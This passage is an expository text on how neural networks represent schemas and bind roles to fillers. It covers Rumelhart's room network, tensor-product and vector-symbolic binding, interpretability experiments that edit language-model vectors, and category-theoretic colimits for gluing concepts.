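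A network can also settle into a stable state that doesn't make sense. Rumelhart and colleagues built another network for the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either left or right. The network has 16 units, two for each corner of the drawing, and normally settles on one of the two readings. With a very strong input, it sometimes settled on an impossible cube with two front faces.

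### Slots, defaults and smaller schemas

The size of a room behaves like a slot in the network. The five size units are connected to one another by negative weights, so normally only one stays on, but any of them can combine with most of the other descriptors. The default size depends on the room: very small for a bathroom, small for a kitchen, medium for a bedroom, large for an office and very large for a living room. Each default is the size unit that receives the most support from the rest of the pattern, so nobody had to enter the defaults as a list.

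Smaller schemas appear as groups of units that strongly support one another. The typical office in this network has no window. Adding both a window and drapes lowers the goodness only slightly, but adding just one of them lowers it more. The typical kitchen has both. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore call the window and its drapes a schema that can be part of several larger ones. Their other examples are the desk with its chair and the easy chair with the floor lamp.

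Because the weights cause all of this behaviour, changing one part of a schema changes the others as the theory predicts. Many accounts of schemas in trained networks have yet to pass this test. But the network represents only how well the parts go together, so it cannot represent that the drapes hang in front of the window. A schema for buying would need more than this, because the buyer, seller, goods and money go together equally well no matter who gives what to whom.

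### Compared with a stored frame

In Minsky's frames, replacing one default leaves the others unchanged unless a programmer has written a rule to change them. People often adjust several defaults at once. For example, a reader who learns that Maria bought her sofa from her brother will probably also lower their guess at the price.

David Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1977 that the default in one slot of a schema should depend on what fills the others, but according to the 1986 chapter, no working system had included this. The room network does this automatically. When Rumelhart and colleagues held both "bed" and "sofa" on, the network settled on a large room with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, which they described as a fancy bedroom. Its size is between the defaults for a bedroom and a living room.

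The designer of a frame also has to decide which features belong to it, which of those can vary, and whether to make a frame for a group of facts at all. In the network, these are all matters of degree. Tightly connected units make a rigid schema, in which activating one part activates the others, and loosely connected units make a flexible one. According to the chapter, "there is no representational object which is a schema", and learning would consist only of changing the weights, with no separate step to create a new schema.

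Some types of room are also more alike than others in the network. States between the typical bedroom and the typical office have fairly high goodness, whereas mixtures of a bedroom, a kitchen and a bathroom have goodness well below zero. A set of separate frames would need an added measure of similarity to represent this.

It is less impressive that the network has exactly five main peaks, because the researchers had asked for five types of room, in equal numbers, and had chosen descriptors that distinguish them. A network trained on a less tidy sample of rooms might have more or fewer peaks, and they might not match the words people use for rooms.

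### Two lamps

The floor lamp has one unit, which is either on or off, so a bedroom with one floor lamp has the same pattern as a bedroom with two. The pattern also cannot represent which lamp is by the bed.

Using more units for each object does not solve the problem. Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that a more realistic network would represent a television as a pattern over many units, with different patterns for different televisions. Those units would act as a slot and the pattern on them as its filler. But a group of units can hold only one pattern at a time. Suppose the lamp by the bed is tall and red and the one on the desk is short and blue. If the units for "tall", "red", "short" and "blue" are all on, the same activity also fits a tall blue lamp and a short red one.

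Rumelhart and colleagues saw the difficulty and illustrate it with a living room that has more than one chair. They propose several groups of units, each able to represent any chair but reserved for a different role in the room. This would work for a bedside lamp and a desk lamp, but someone has to decide in advance how many lamps a room can have and what roles they can play. Each group also needs its own copy of the network's knowledge about lamps. McClelland (1985), in *Putting Knowledge in its Place*, had already noted that processing several patterns at once required ready-made copies of the network. He proposed keeping the connection information in one central store and loading it into general-purpose units when needed. Another remedy is binding, which would let the same units hold both lamps.

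The room network also cannot represent the order of events, which a restaurant script needs. Once it settles, its state stays the same until the input changes. To produce a sequence, Rumelhart and colleagues connected two networks that play noughts and crosses. Each settles on a move, which changes the board for the other, so together they can play through an imagined game. But the researchers wired the 67 units of each network by hand, including 40 that detect patterns such as two pieces in a row, so this example does not show how a network could learn a script.

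### What "schema" means for present networks

The idea of schemas as stable states has recently returned in discussions of language models. Samiei and colleagues trace it to Smolensky's Harmony Theory, also from 1986, whose "harmony" is a close relative of the goodness function. They propose that a schema in a language model is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a highly probable sequence of words. Their evidence consists of three similarities to human learning:

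- A model can use new information in its prompt without any change to its weights, provided the information fits what it learned in training. Samiei and colleagues compare this to the way people quickly absorb facts that fit a schema.
- When the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned, it may keep only the parts that agree, or invent details that fit better. They compare this to Piaget's assimilation.
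- Information that fits poorly requires further training, which changes the weights and can overwrite older knowledge. This resembles accommodation.

All three similarities concern how easily a model takes in new information. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that any memory stored in a distributed network would behave the same way, and conclude that schemas are the abstract end of a continuous range of memories rather than a separate kind of thing. The similarities therefore support the claim that earlier knowledge shapes new learning in these models, but they are not evidence of slots and fillers. The term "stable state" fits a standard transformer only loosely, because a transformer computes each word in a fixed number of steps rather than running until its activations stop changing.

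Neuroscientists often use "schema" in a sense that does not require slots. *To update or to create?* (Sekeres and colleagues, 2024) describes a schema as an adaptable framework of associations from repeated experience that speeds up the processing of new information and depends on particular brain regions. The brain-imaging study *Schematic memory components converge within angular gyrus during retrieval* applies four criteria from earlier work: a schema has an associative structure, comes from many episodes, leaves out the detail of single episodes, and can adapt. The room network meets the first three. It might meet the fourth if it learned its weights, but Rumelhart and colleagues did not test that. A network could have a bedroom schema by these criteria and still be unable to identify which lamp is by the bed.

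Other researchers give the schema its own representation, which the 1986 account did not do. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes a model by Hwu and Krichmar in which a schema is a set of objects that share a context, such as a room. One part of the network learns to perform tasks, while another encodes which schema applies and sends a sparse pattern of activity to the first. Without this second part, learning a new task overwrites the old ones. This is evidence that a context signal protects memories, though the signal itself need not contain any structure.

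Research on reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, emphasizes what a schema leaves out. Bein and Niv (2025), in *Schemas, reinforcement learning and the medial prefrontal cortex*, connect schemas with dimensionality reduction, or describing a situation by fewer features. They suggest that this connection explains why the same part of the brain's frontal lobe is involved in both schemas and reinforcement learning. Their proposal is about brains, but it could apply to any network that learns to ignore irrelevant detail.

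Samiei and colleagues also cite studies in which language models find schemas in data, for example by matching the fields of one database to those of another. These schemas do have explicit slots, but the slots are in the data and the model's output, so the studies don't show what the model uses internally.

The two lamps are less of a problem for a transformer than for the room network. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so each mention of a lamp has its own vector, much as if it had as many copies of its lamp knowledge as it needed. These vectors distinguish the lamps, but the model still has to record which one is by the bed.

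## Roles and fillers stored in one vector

A language model that reads about one lamp by the bed and another on the desk has to record which lamp is where. The problem of how a network can do this is called the binding problem. The letters "b" and "d" are a simple example. Both consist of a post and a bowl, and they differ only in which part is on which side. Suppose a network represents the post as (2, 1) and the bowl as (1, 3). If it represents a letter by adding the vectors of its parts, both "b" and "d" become (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4).

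The network could instead have one vector for "post on the left", another for "post on the right", and so on. This distinguishes the letters, but the two vectors for posts could be as unrelated as the indivisible features in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The network also needs a new vector for every combination, which would mean five million vectors for 50,000 words and 100 grammatical positions.

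### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990, Smolensky proposed binding each filler to its role by multiplication. In this example, the fillers are the post and the bowl, and the roles are the two sides of the letter. (Letter Spirit combined shape and side in a single role, such as "left post".) The left role has the vector (1, 0), and the right role has (0, 1).

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The results form a matrix with one row per filler number and one column per role number. For a post on the left, the rows are (2 × 1, 2 × 0) and (1 × 1, 1 × 0), or (2, 0) and (1, 0). Adding the matrices for the two parts gives the matrix for the letter. In this table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

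| Letter | Left part ⊗ left | Right part ⊗ right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (2, 0) / (1, 0) | (0, 1) / (0, 3) | (2, 1) / (1, 3) |
| d | (1, 0) / (3, 0) | (0, 2) / (0, 1) | (1, 2) / (3, 1) |

The two letters now have different matrices. To find out what is on the left of "b", the network multiplies its matrix by the vector for left. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. The answer is (2, 1), the post. This step is called unbinding. In general, if *T* is the sum of the bound pairs *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*, then

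*T rⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* (*rᵢ* · *rⱼ*) *fᵢ*

The dot product *rᵢ* · *rⱼ* multiplies the matching numbers of two role vectors and adds the results. If this product is 1 for a role with itself and 0 for any two different roles, only the right filler remains in the sum.

With these simple role vectors, the columns of the matrix are the two fillers side by side, like the separate groups of units that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed for different chairs. Other role vectors mix the fillers. If left is (0.6, 0.8) and right is (−0.8, 0.6), the matrix for "b" is (0.4, 2.2) / (−1.8, 2.6), and neither column matches the vector for the post or the bowl. Multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) still gives the left filler, (2, 1), because the dot product of the two roles is still 0.

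When that dot product is not 0, the fillers interfere. Suppose left is (1, 0) and right is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The matrix for "b" is then (2.6, 0.8) / (2.8, 2.4), and unbinding with left gives

(2.6, 2.8) = (2, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 3)

This is the post plus 60% of the bowl. It is about 1.9 from the post and 1.6 from the bowl, so a network that selected the nearest known shape would wrongly put the bowl on the left.

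The network can avoid the error by unbinding instead with a vector whose dot product is 1 with left and 0 with right. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), and multiplying the matrix by it gives (2, 1) again. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that such vectors always exist if the roles are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a third role would make some interference unavoidable. If left and right had the same vector, the fillers would add up to (3, 4) again.

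### Schemes that keep the vector small

A filler can itself be a structure. For example, the matrix for "b" could fill the role of first letter in a word. But the representation grows with each level of nesting. In this example, a shape has two numbers, a letter has four, and a letter bound to its place in a word has eight. If every filler and role vector had 500 numbers, a bound pair would have 250,000, and binding that pair to another role would produce 125 million numbers. In *Biological cognition*, a draft book chapter, the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith suggests that this growth did more than any philosophical objection to stop modellers from adopting tensor products.

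Tony Plate solved this by compressing the matrix with an operation called circular convolution. For two-number vectors, this means adding up each diagonal of the matrix. With the original roles, the matrix for "b" is (2, 1) / (1, 3), so its diagonals add up to 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 1 = 2. The letter "b" becomes (5, 2) and "d" becomes (2, 5). Each has only two numbers, the same as the vector for a single shape.

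Two numbers cannot hold everything that was in four, so unbinding is now approximate. Unbinding "b" with left gives (5, 2), which matches neither shape but is nearer to the post (a distance of 3.2) than to the bowl (4.1). Unbinding with right gives (2, 5), which is nearer to the bowl. Choosing the nearest known item is called clean-up, and practical systems use much longer vectors so that it rarely fails.

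Ross Gayler and Pentti Kanerva devised similar schemes, and Gayler named the family vector-symbolic architectures. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe another approach, in which each role has its own matrix. With a matrix *A* for left and *B* for right, the vector for the letter "b" is *A* × post + *B* × bowl.

| Scheme | How it binds | Size of a bound pair | Recovered filler | Nesting |
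|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Multiplies every number by every other | *n*² | Exact if roles are independent | Size multiplies at each level |
| Circular convolution (Plate) | Adds up the diagonals of the tensor product | *n* | Approximate | Limited by noise |
| Multiply-Add-Permute (Gayler) | Multiplies matching numbers | *n* | Approximate | Limited by noise |
| Binary Spatter Codes (Kanerva) | Marks where two strings of 0s and 1s differ | *n* | Approximate | Limited by noise |
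| Matrix binding | Multiplies the filler by its role's matrix | *n* | Approximate, with more error for longer lists | Applies the matrices repeatedly |

Here *n* is the length of the original vectors. In the compressed schemes, the number of levels a vector can hold depends on its length and on how many different symbols the system has to tell apart. Eliasmith considers the eventual errors an advantage for a theory of the mind, because people also make mistakes when a task gets too complex.

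Category theory has rarely been applied to these schemes. Shaw's thesis, *Categories as a Foundation for both Learning and Reasoning* (2025), presents what Shaw describes as the first attempt to formalise them in categorical terms. It covers binding and adding, and proves that the ideal way to do both is to combine vectors entry by entry. Circular convolution also fits this description, since it multiplies vectors entry by entry after a change of coordinates. The proof could guide the design of new schemes, but it doesn't show whether trained networks use any of them.

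### Tensor products in networks that nobody designed to have them

Smolensky proposed a way to build structure into a network. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) asked whether ordinary networks learn something similar by themselves. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on lists of up to six digits. Each network had an encoder, which compressed the list into a single vector, and a decoder, which produced the output from that vector alone.

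The researchers then guessed what the roles were, such as "first digit" and "second digit". They built a second model that could only compute a tensor product with those roles and apply one linear transformation to the result. They adjusted its filler and role vectors until its output was as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. They then gave this output to the original decoder, without retraining it, and counted how often the decoder still produced the whole list correctly. They repeated this for several sets of roles and four tasks.

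| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Position from both ends | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the list | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort it | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

If every digit has the same role, the model records which digits are present but not their order, as when "b" and "d" had the same sum. This scheme was useless for the first three tasks but almost as good as any other for sorting, where the original order is irrelevant. The networks therefore seem to have learned positions only when the task required them. The decoder also affected which roles fitted. When it built its output as a tree, positions in a tree fitted best. Networks whose decoders worked in both directions at once did not fit any of the proposed roles, possibly because they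 had not learned the task well. The version whose encoder and decoder both worked this way got only 83% of lists right.

A researcher who has to guess the roles may miss the ones a network uses, so Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, let the imitation model learn its own. They imitated a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial task that translates commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means to turn left twice and jump. The network got 98.5% of new commands right. The imitation preserved at most 44% of correct answers with hand-designed roles, but 94.8% with up to 50 learned roles.

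Soulos and colleagues also worked out what most of the learned roles meant. One role was used only for the word "and", and another appeared only in commands containing "after", so together they indicated how to order the two halves of a command. Most others marked positions within a half. From these patterns, the researchers wrote rules that predicted every role in 98.7% of the test commands.

They then edited the network's vectors. Starting from the vector for "jump opposite left", they subtracted "opposite" bound to its role and added "around" bound to the same role. The decoder, which had never received the word "around", now alternated left turns with jumps, as "jump around left" requires. Long chains of such edits also usually produced the right actions. In categorical terms, the experiment tests whether a square commutes. Changing the word and then encoding the command should lead to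 the same actions as encoding the original command and then editing the vector. Changing the representation of one part changed the output as predicted, which is the kind of evidence needed in the sofa example.

The results for ordinary sentences were much weaker. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested four networks that turn sentences into vectors, trained for purposes such as judging the mood of a film review or whether one sentence follows from another. They gave the original vectors and their imitations to the same classifiers and compared the answers. On three of four tasks, imitations that gave every word the same role worked about as well as those that used positions. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another. For one of the networks, an imitation with tree positions led to the same answer as the original 76% of the time on this task, compared with 58% when all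 words had the same role. A separate test with carefully matched sentences also found some sensitivity to structure. Soulos and colleagues tried learned roles on the same four networks and still found little evidence of structure.

Both groups suspected that the training was responsible. A classifier can do well on many of these tasks while ignoring word order, so training did little to make the networks record it, just as it did little to make the sorting network record positions.

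### Role-filler structure in language models

Language models do have to keep track of word order, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger structure in them. A transformer has no single vector for a sentence, so the researchers first examined the vector for the full stop, where a model can gather information about everything before it. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then replaced the vector with a tensor product built to imitate it. In seven language models, when the tensor product used the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet".

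In longer sentences with varied grammar, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than grammatical roles. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order, so finding out who did what still requires working out the grammar. This first experiment also does not show whether the language models themselves use the structure, because the researchers used their own decoder.

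In a second experiment, McCoy and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b itself answer problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced the model's vectors for every word in the changing part of the input, in all 25 layers, with tensor products. The roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x", and each word's vector also encoded the earlier words. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

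They also made 31 kinds of edit to individual parts. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they replaced the 3 with an 8 inside the model, which should change its answer from −14 to −34. Such arithmetic edits worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they kept the word "polite" but changed its role so that it described the economists, and in 98% of cases the model answered as if the sentence had been written that way. The average success rate over all 31 kinds was 90.3%.

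Edits to fillers usually worked even when the researchers changed only the edited word's own vector. Edits to roles worked much less well unless the researchers also changed the vectors for other words that recorded the edited word's position. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's vector and its role across the vectors for many words.

These edits could also succeed if the network had a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of filler and role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when they fitted the tensor product. For instance, the fitting data might include "C" in other places and other letters in third place, but never "C" in third place. If combinations were unrelated, the fitted model could place the left-out ones only by chance. Three of them can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so it would be right one time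 in six. It did better than this for nearly all the networks and tasks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

This test concerns the form of the vectors, and it did not withhold any combinations from the language models themselves. Earlier studies had found that networks often fail on new combinations. For example, networks that had read "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. A network might have well-organised vectors for every combination in its training data but no useful vectors for the rest.

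The 2026 results refute any general claim that networks trained on ordinary text represent sentences as unordered collections of words. The earlier findings about the four sentence encoders may still be correct. Those networks were trained differently and were often tested on classification, which may not depend on word order, whereas the full-stop test required every word to be in the right place.

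A successful imitation also does not fully determine how the network represents its input. All the major vector-symbolic schemes are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear transformation, so the method cannot show which of them a network uses. The roles may also contain more detail than the network does. For example, roles that count from both ends can imitate a network that counts only from the left. Extra roles do not guarantee a good fit, though. In the 2026 tests on lists of letters, 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than 21 roles based on positions from both ends.

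Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the variation in the original vectors the imitation captures. For simple sentences, tensor products captured over 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but as little as just over 60% in general language models. The rest might be noise or information that the chosen roles omit.

Zhang and McCoy also used their fitted tensor products to explain older findings. One concerns linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a network's activations, such as the subject of a sentence. In a tensor product, such a probe performs unbinding. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies this idea to the board game Othello, treating the 64 squares as roles and "empty", "current player" and "opponent" as fillers. Its probe learns one vector per square and one per filler, rather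 than unrelated directions for each square, and recovers what occupies each square by unbinding.

### How a language model finds the right filler

The tensor product describes what a model has stored, but the model also has to retrieve it. Suppose a text states that Maria bought the sofa, Omar bought the lamp and Chen bought the desk, and the model is asked what Omar bought. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), most researchers had assumed that models use position, working out that Omar is in the second purchase and then retrieving the item from that purchase. The paper examines how this method becomes less reliable as the number of purchases grows, and argues that models also use two other mechanisms.

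In the lexical mechanism, the model retrieves the item stored with the name "Omar". This works when the name comes before the item, because the vector for "lamp" can then contain information about Omar. It fails for the question "Who bought the lamp?", because "Omar" comes before "lamp" and a word's vector in these models cannot contain information about later words. For such questions, the paper proposes a reflexive mechanism, in which the model retrieves a pointer to the word "Omar" and then uses the pointer to find the word itself.

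These findings suggest that a model may not use one fixed set of roles. In the positional mechanism, the lamp's role is something like "item in the second purchase", but in the lexical one it is closer to "thing bought with Omar". Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss the possibility that a model marks related words with matching identity tags. These tags would have no meaning of their own, so a search for features that correspond to something in the text could miss them.

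Transformers might use attention to bind roles to fillers. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets each attention step as adding one or more bound pairs to a running sum of vectors. The paper describes this interpretation as only approximate for real models, because the vectors that should act as roles are not fully orthogonal and one part of the attention mechanism often has several functions. McCoy and colleagues describe the vectors that GPT-OSS ends up with, but they do not claim that it ever computes a tensor product. How it produces those vectors is still unknown.

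### Symbols in disguise, or something else

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that, in Eliasmith's summary, tensor products merely show that a network can implement a standard symbolic system. On this view, the symbols explain how thought works and the vectors are only the hardware. The mathematics gives this view some support, since unbinding is exact when the roles are independent, tensor products can represent structures within structures, and Smolensky showed that they support the basic operations of LISP, a programming language built around lists. The edits to GPT-OSS also support it, because a description in terms of words and roles was enough to predict how the model's answers would change.

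At the other extreme, some connectionists hold that symbols are at best a rough description of what networks do and should have no place in explaining how they work. The 2026 edits are hard to reconcile with this view. Changing the part of the vectors that corresponds to "adjective describing the object" reliably moved the adjective to the subject, which we would not expect if that phrase were only a convenient label.

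Smolensky's position is between the two: networks approach symbolic systems as a limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues argue that their results support this. Their edits worked 90.3% of the time, whereas edits to a true symbolic system would always work. Further evidence comes from the full stops in complex sentences. A decoder trained to read GPT-OSS's own vectors reconstructed only 71% of sentences exactly from the model's middle layer, but 96% from the tensor-product imitations. The researchers interpret this to mean that the decoder relies on a symbolic pattern that is cleaner in the imitations than in the model's own vectors.

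These errors alone are not enough to reject the implementation view. Ordinary computers also make errors when their circuits are noisy, but they are still running programs. Some of the failed edits may also be due to the researchers' imperfect estimates of the model's vectors.

The form of the vectors is a better argument for a real difference. The string "A&B" contains "A", but the matrix (0.4, 2.2) / (−1.8, 2.6) for "b" has no separate piece that is the post, although multiplying the matrix by the right vector recovers the post exactly. Whether this matrix counts as symbolic depends on whether a symbolic representation must contain separate tokens or only let the system recover and replace each part.

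Eliasmith concludes that a system built on the compressed schemes cannot be a classical symbolic one. Each binding loses information, so the whole no longer contains its parts in full and unbinding recovers them only approximately. It is still an open question whether language models' departures from an exact tensor product are useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest that they might let a model combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of real language. Researchers could test this by replacing a model's vectors with exact tensor products on tasks that need both. If the departures are only noise, the model should do at least as well without them.

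## Concepts glued together from shared parts

In many concepts the parts overlap, unlike the post and bowl of a "b", which are separate and have their own roles. The top of the upright in a "T" is also the middle of the crossbar, and in a purchase, the person who gives the money also receives the goods. Category theory describes such a concept as several smaller objects glued together where they overlap. Some researchers have proposed that people or neural networks build concepts this way.

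### Three letters from two bars

A pushout glues two objects together along a shared part. An invented example uses graphs, which are points joined by links. A vertical bar has a top, a middle and a bottom point, each linked to the next. A horizontal bar has a left, a middle and a right point, linked in the same way. In the category of graphs, an arrow sends each point of one graph to a point of another and keeps linked points linked.

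A third graph, *P*, has a single point. One arrow, *f*, sends this point to a point on the vertical bar *V*, and another arrow, *g*, sends it to a point on the horizontal bar *H*. The pushout glues those two points into one and keeps all the others apart. The bars have six points and four links in total, so every result has five points and four links. The letters differ in how many neighbours their points have.

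| Place on the vertical bar | Place on the horizontal bar | Result | Neighbours of the shared point | Neighbours of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Left | L | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Top | Middle | T | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Middle | Middle | + | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Only *f* and *g* distinguish the three letters, which is why the theory treats the arrows as part of the concept.

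These graphs leave out angle and orientation. The nine ways to choose one point on each bar produce only three different graphs. Joining any end to any end gives a chain of five points, so "L", Γ, a squared-off "7" and a long straight line are all the same graph. An upside-down "T" is the same as an upright one. Labelling each link "down" or "right", and requiring arrows to preserve the labels, makes all nine results different. Bayesian Program Learning, which describes letters by pen strokes, represents much more geometry than these graphs do.

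### Finding a "T" in a picture

Mathematicians define the pushout without mentioning points or links. The letter *T* comes with an arrow *i* from the vertical bar and an arrow *j* from the horizontal bar, and *i* ∘ *f* = *j* ∘ *g*, so both routes from the shared point end in the same place. *T* also has a universal property. Suppose *X* is any other graph, with arrows *u* from *V* and *w* from *H* such that *u* ∘ *f* = *w* ∘ *g*. Then there is exactly one arrow *h* from *T* to *X* for which

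*h* ∘ *i* = *u* and *h* ∘ *j* = *w*

If *X* is a picture full of marks, this becomes a rule for recognition. The arrow *u* locates a vertical bar in the picture, and *w* locates a horizontal one. The equation requires the top of the vertical bar to be the middle of the horizontal one. A system can therefore find a "T" by finding two bars that meet this way. If it can already find bars, it needs no separate template for the letter.

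Requiring "exactly one" arrow rules out two kinds of wrong answer. If a candidate also merged the foot of the "T" with the right end of its crossbar, it would have no suitable arrow to a picture in which those points are apart. If a candidate had an extra loose point, that point could go anywhere in the picture, so there would be more than one suitable arrow.

Brown and Porter (2003), in *Category Theory and Higher Dimensional Algebra*, explained the same idea to neuroscientists using overlapping sets. Defining a function on the union of two sets is the same as defining one function on each set, provided the two functions agree on the overlap. They also mention the least common multiple. In a category where an arrow from one number to another means that the first divides the second, gluing 4 and 6 along their common divisor 2 gives 12, because 4 and 6 both divide 12, and 12 divides every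 number that they both divide.

This rule can detect a letter that isn't there, because an arrow can send two points to the same place. In a picture containing only a vertical line of three points, the vertical bar of an "L" fits on the line from top to bottom, and the horizontal bar fits on it from bottom to top. The bars agree at their shared point, so the straight line counts as an "L" under the rule. Labelled links prevent this particular mistake, because a bar made of "right" links cannot fit on "down" links. In general, a pushout specifies which parts must coincide in an instance of the concept, but it does not stop other parts from coinciding too.

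### Gluing more than two parts

A colimit extends the pushout to any number of objects and arrows, which together form a diagram. An object is a candidate if every object in the diagram has an arrow to it and all the resulting triangles commute. The colimit is the candidate with exactly one compatible arrow to every other candidate. Geman's capital "E" is the colimit of a diagram with four bars, three single points and six arrows. Each point has one arrow to the upright and one to a horizontal bar. The four bars have 12 points in total, and merging three pairs leaves nine.

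The schema for buying is a pushout of two copies of the three-slot schema for giving. The shared part has two slots, one for each person, and the arrows cross, so that the giver in the first copy is the receiver in the second. The result has 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 slots, for the buyer, the seller, the money and the goods. If the arrows did not cross, there would still be four slots, but one person would give both presents to the other. The crossed schema also fits two friends who exchange presents, so to describe a sale, a modeller has to add that one of the gifts is money and that each is given in return for the other.

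Brown and Porter compare a colimit to email. The sending server splits a message into labelled pieces, and the receiving server reassembles the same message whichever routes the pieces took. They ask whether the brain combines information from the senses in a similar way. They leave the question open and warn against expecting too much too soon, because existing mathematics may not suit the task.

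### Healy and Caudell's category of concepts

Michael Healy and Thomas Caudell tried to connect colimits with actual networks. In *Generalized Lattices Express Parallel Distributed Concept Learning* (2007), they define a concept as a small logical theory with a vocabulary and some axioms. An arrow from one concept to another translates the first concept's vocabulary into the second's, and every translated axiom must follow from the second's axioms. Arrows therefore run from abstract concepts to more specific ones.

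Their example is how colour fits into the concept of apples. The concept of colour contains one arbitrary colour, *c*, and an axiom that some item has it. The concepts of red, yellow and green replace *c* with a particular colour. The concept of apples has an axiom that some apple is red, some apple is yellow and some apple is green. The arrows from colour to apples by way of red, yellow and green are different because each sends *c* to a different colour.

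The lattice of the definitional theories allows at most one link between two concepts. It can record that apples involve colour, but not that they involve it in three ways. Healy and Caudell therefore describe a category as a generalised lattice. They also point out that without the constant *c* there would be only one arrow instead of three.

Healy and Caudell build the concept of a triangle as a colimit. A shared concept contains three points and the axiom that any two points define a line. Three further concepts each add one line through two of the points. Gluing them along the shared concept merges nine named points into three, each lying on two of the lines. As in the letter example, the gluing does not prevent further coincidences. Healy and Caudell intend the third point to lie off each line, but none of their axioms requires it. Three distinct points on one line therefore also satisfy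 their concept of a triangle.

### From concepts to nodes

A functor then maps the category of concepts to a category that describes a network with a particular architecture and set of weights. It sends concepts to nodes and concept arrows to the connection pathways between nodes. *Neural Networks, Knowledge and Cognition* (Healy and Caudell, 2004) describes learning as deriving colimits and limits. A limit is a colimit with the arrows reversed, so here it extracts a more abstract concept from several specific ones.

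There are infinitely many concepts, and a network has learned only some of them, so the functor may send several concepts to the same place. An investigator has to check which distinctions the functor preserves, as with the map that sent every height difference to zero.

Brains and large networks have several regions, and each may represent the same concepts in its own way. Healy and Caudell give each region its own functor and connect the functors with natural transformations. Suppose *F* is the functor for a region that processes vision and *G* is the functor for a region that combines the senses. A natural transformation α provides an arrow α*ₐ* from *F*(*a*) to *G*(*a*) for every concept *a*, and for every concept arrow *s* from *a* to *b* it satisfies

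*G*(*s*) ∘ α*ₐ* = α*_b* ∘ *F*(*s*)

For example, let *s* be the arrow from colour to apples by way of red. One route goes from colour to apples inside the visual region and then crosses to the combining region. The other crosses first and then goes from colour to apples. If the connections linked red in the visual region to green in the combining region, the square would not commute, even though each region was consistent by itself.

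Concept arrows run from colour to apple, but instances run the other way, because every red apple is also an example of something with a colour. Healy and Caudell infer that any input that activates the node for apples must also activate the node for colour, which an experimenter could check. They regard this requirement as a mathematical reason for networks to have feedback connections. However, a network without feedback can meet it by detecting colours first and using them to detect apples. Feedback becomes necessary when the network recognises the apple from something else, such as its outline.

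The requirement also doesn't cover how the parts fit together. "L", "T" and "+" should all activate the nodes for both bars, so an investigator cannot use this test to determine whether the network distinguishes the three shapes. The investigator would also have to find out how the network represents the point the bars share.

### A test on satellite-style images

In *Applying category theory to improve the performance of a neural architecture* (2009), Healy and several colleagues used the theory to redesign ART-1, a network that sorts binary inputs into groups by comparing them with stored templates. They used the redesigned network to process multispectral images, which record several bands of light. Healy and Caudell report that the redesign produced images of significantly higher quality.

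Healy's 2006 slides compare a multispectral image from the standard network with one from a version that had limits added. The slides also list different settings for the two networks, 0.795 and 0.55 respectively, so the limits were not the only difference. The result suggests that the theory can help engineers design networks, but it is not evidence that networks develop such structures by themselves, because the researchers built the limits in. The comparison also tested limits, which form abstractions, rather than the gluing that makes a triangle from lines.

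In 2010, Healy described an extension of the theory to sequences of events, in which a growing sequence is a colimit. This would let the theory represent something like a restaurant script, which the room network could not.

Linking concepts to nodes is also difficult because, in the networks researchers now study, a feature is usually a pattern over many units. Healy and Caudell (2016) claim in *The Neural Representation of Concepts at the Sensor Level* that their concept representations are both local and distributed. But to apply the theory to a trained language model, an investigator would first have to decide which patterns count as objects and which computations count as arrows, and that choice would settle much of the question in advance.

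### Yuan's succinct representations

*Succinct Representations for Concepts* (Yuan, 2023) addresses the problem that ChatGPT and similar models can give false answers that look accurate. A model would fully understand a concept if it passed every possible task involving it, but nobody can run every task, so Yuan proposes checking a decomposition of the concept instead. For example, "wall clock" decomposes into "clock that can be put on the wall", and either phrase can follow "buying a" with the same meaning.

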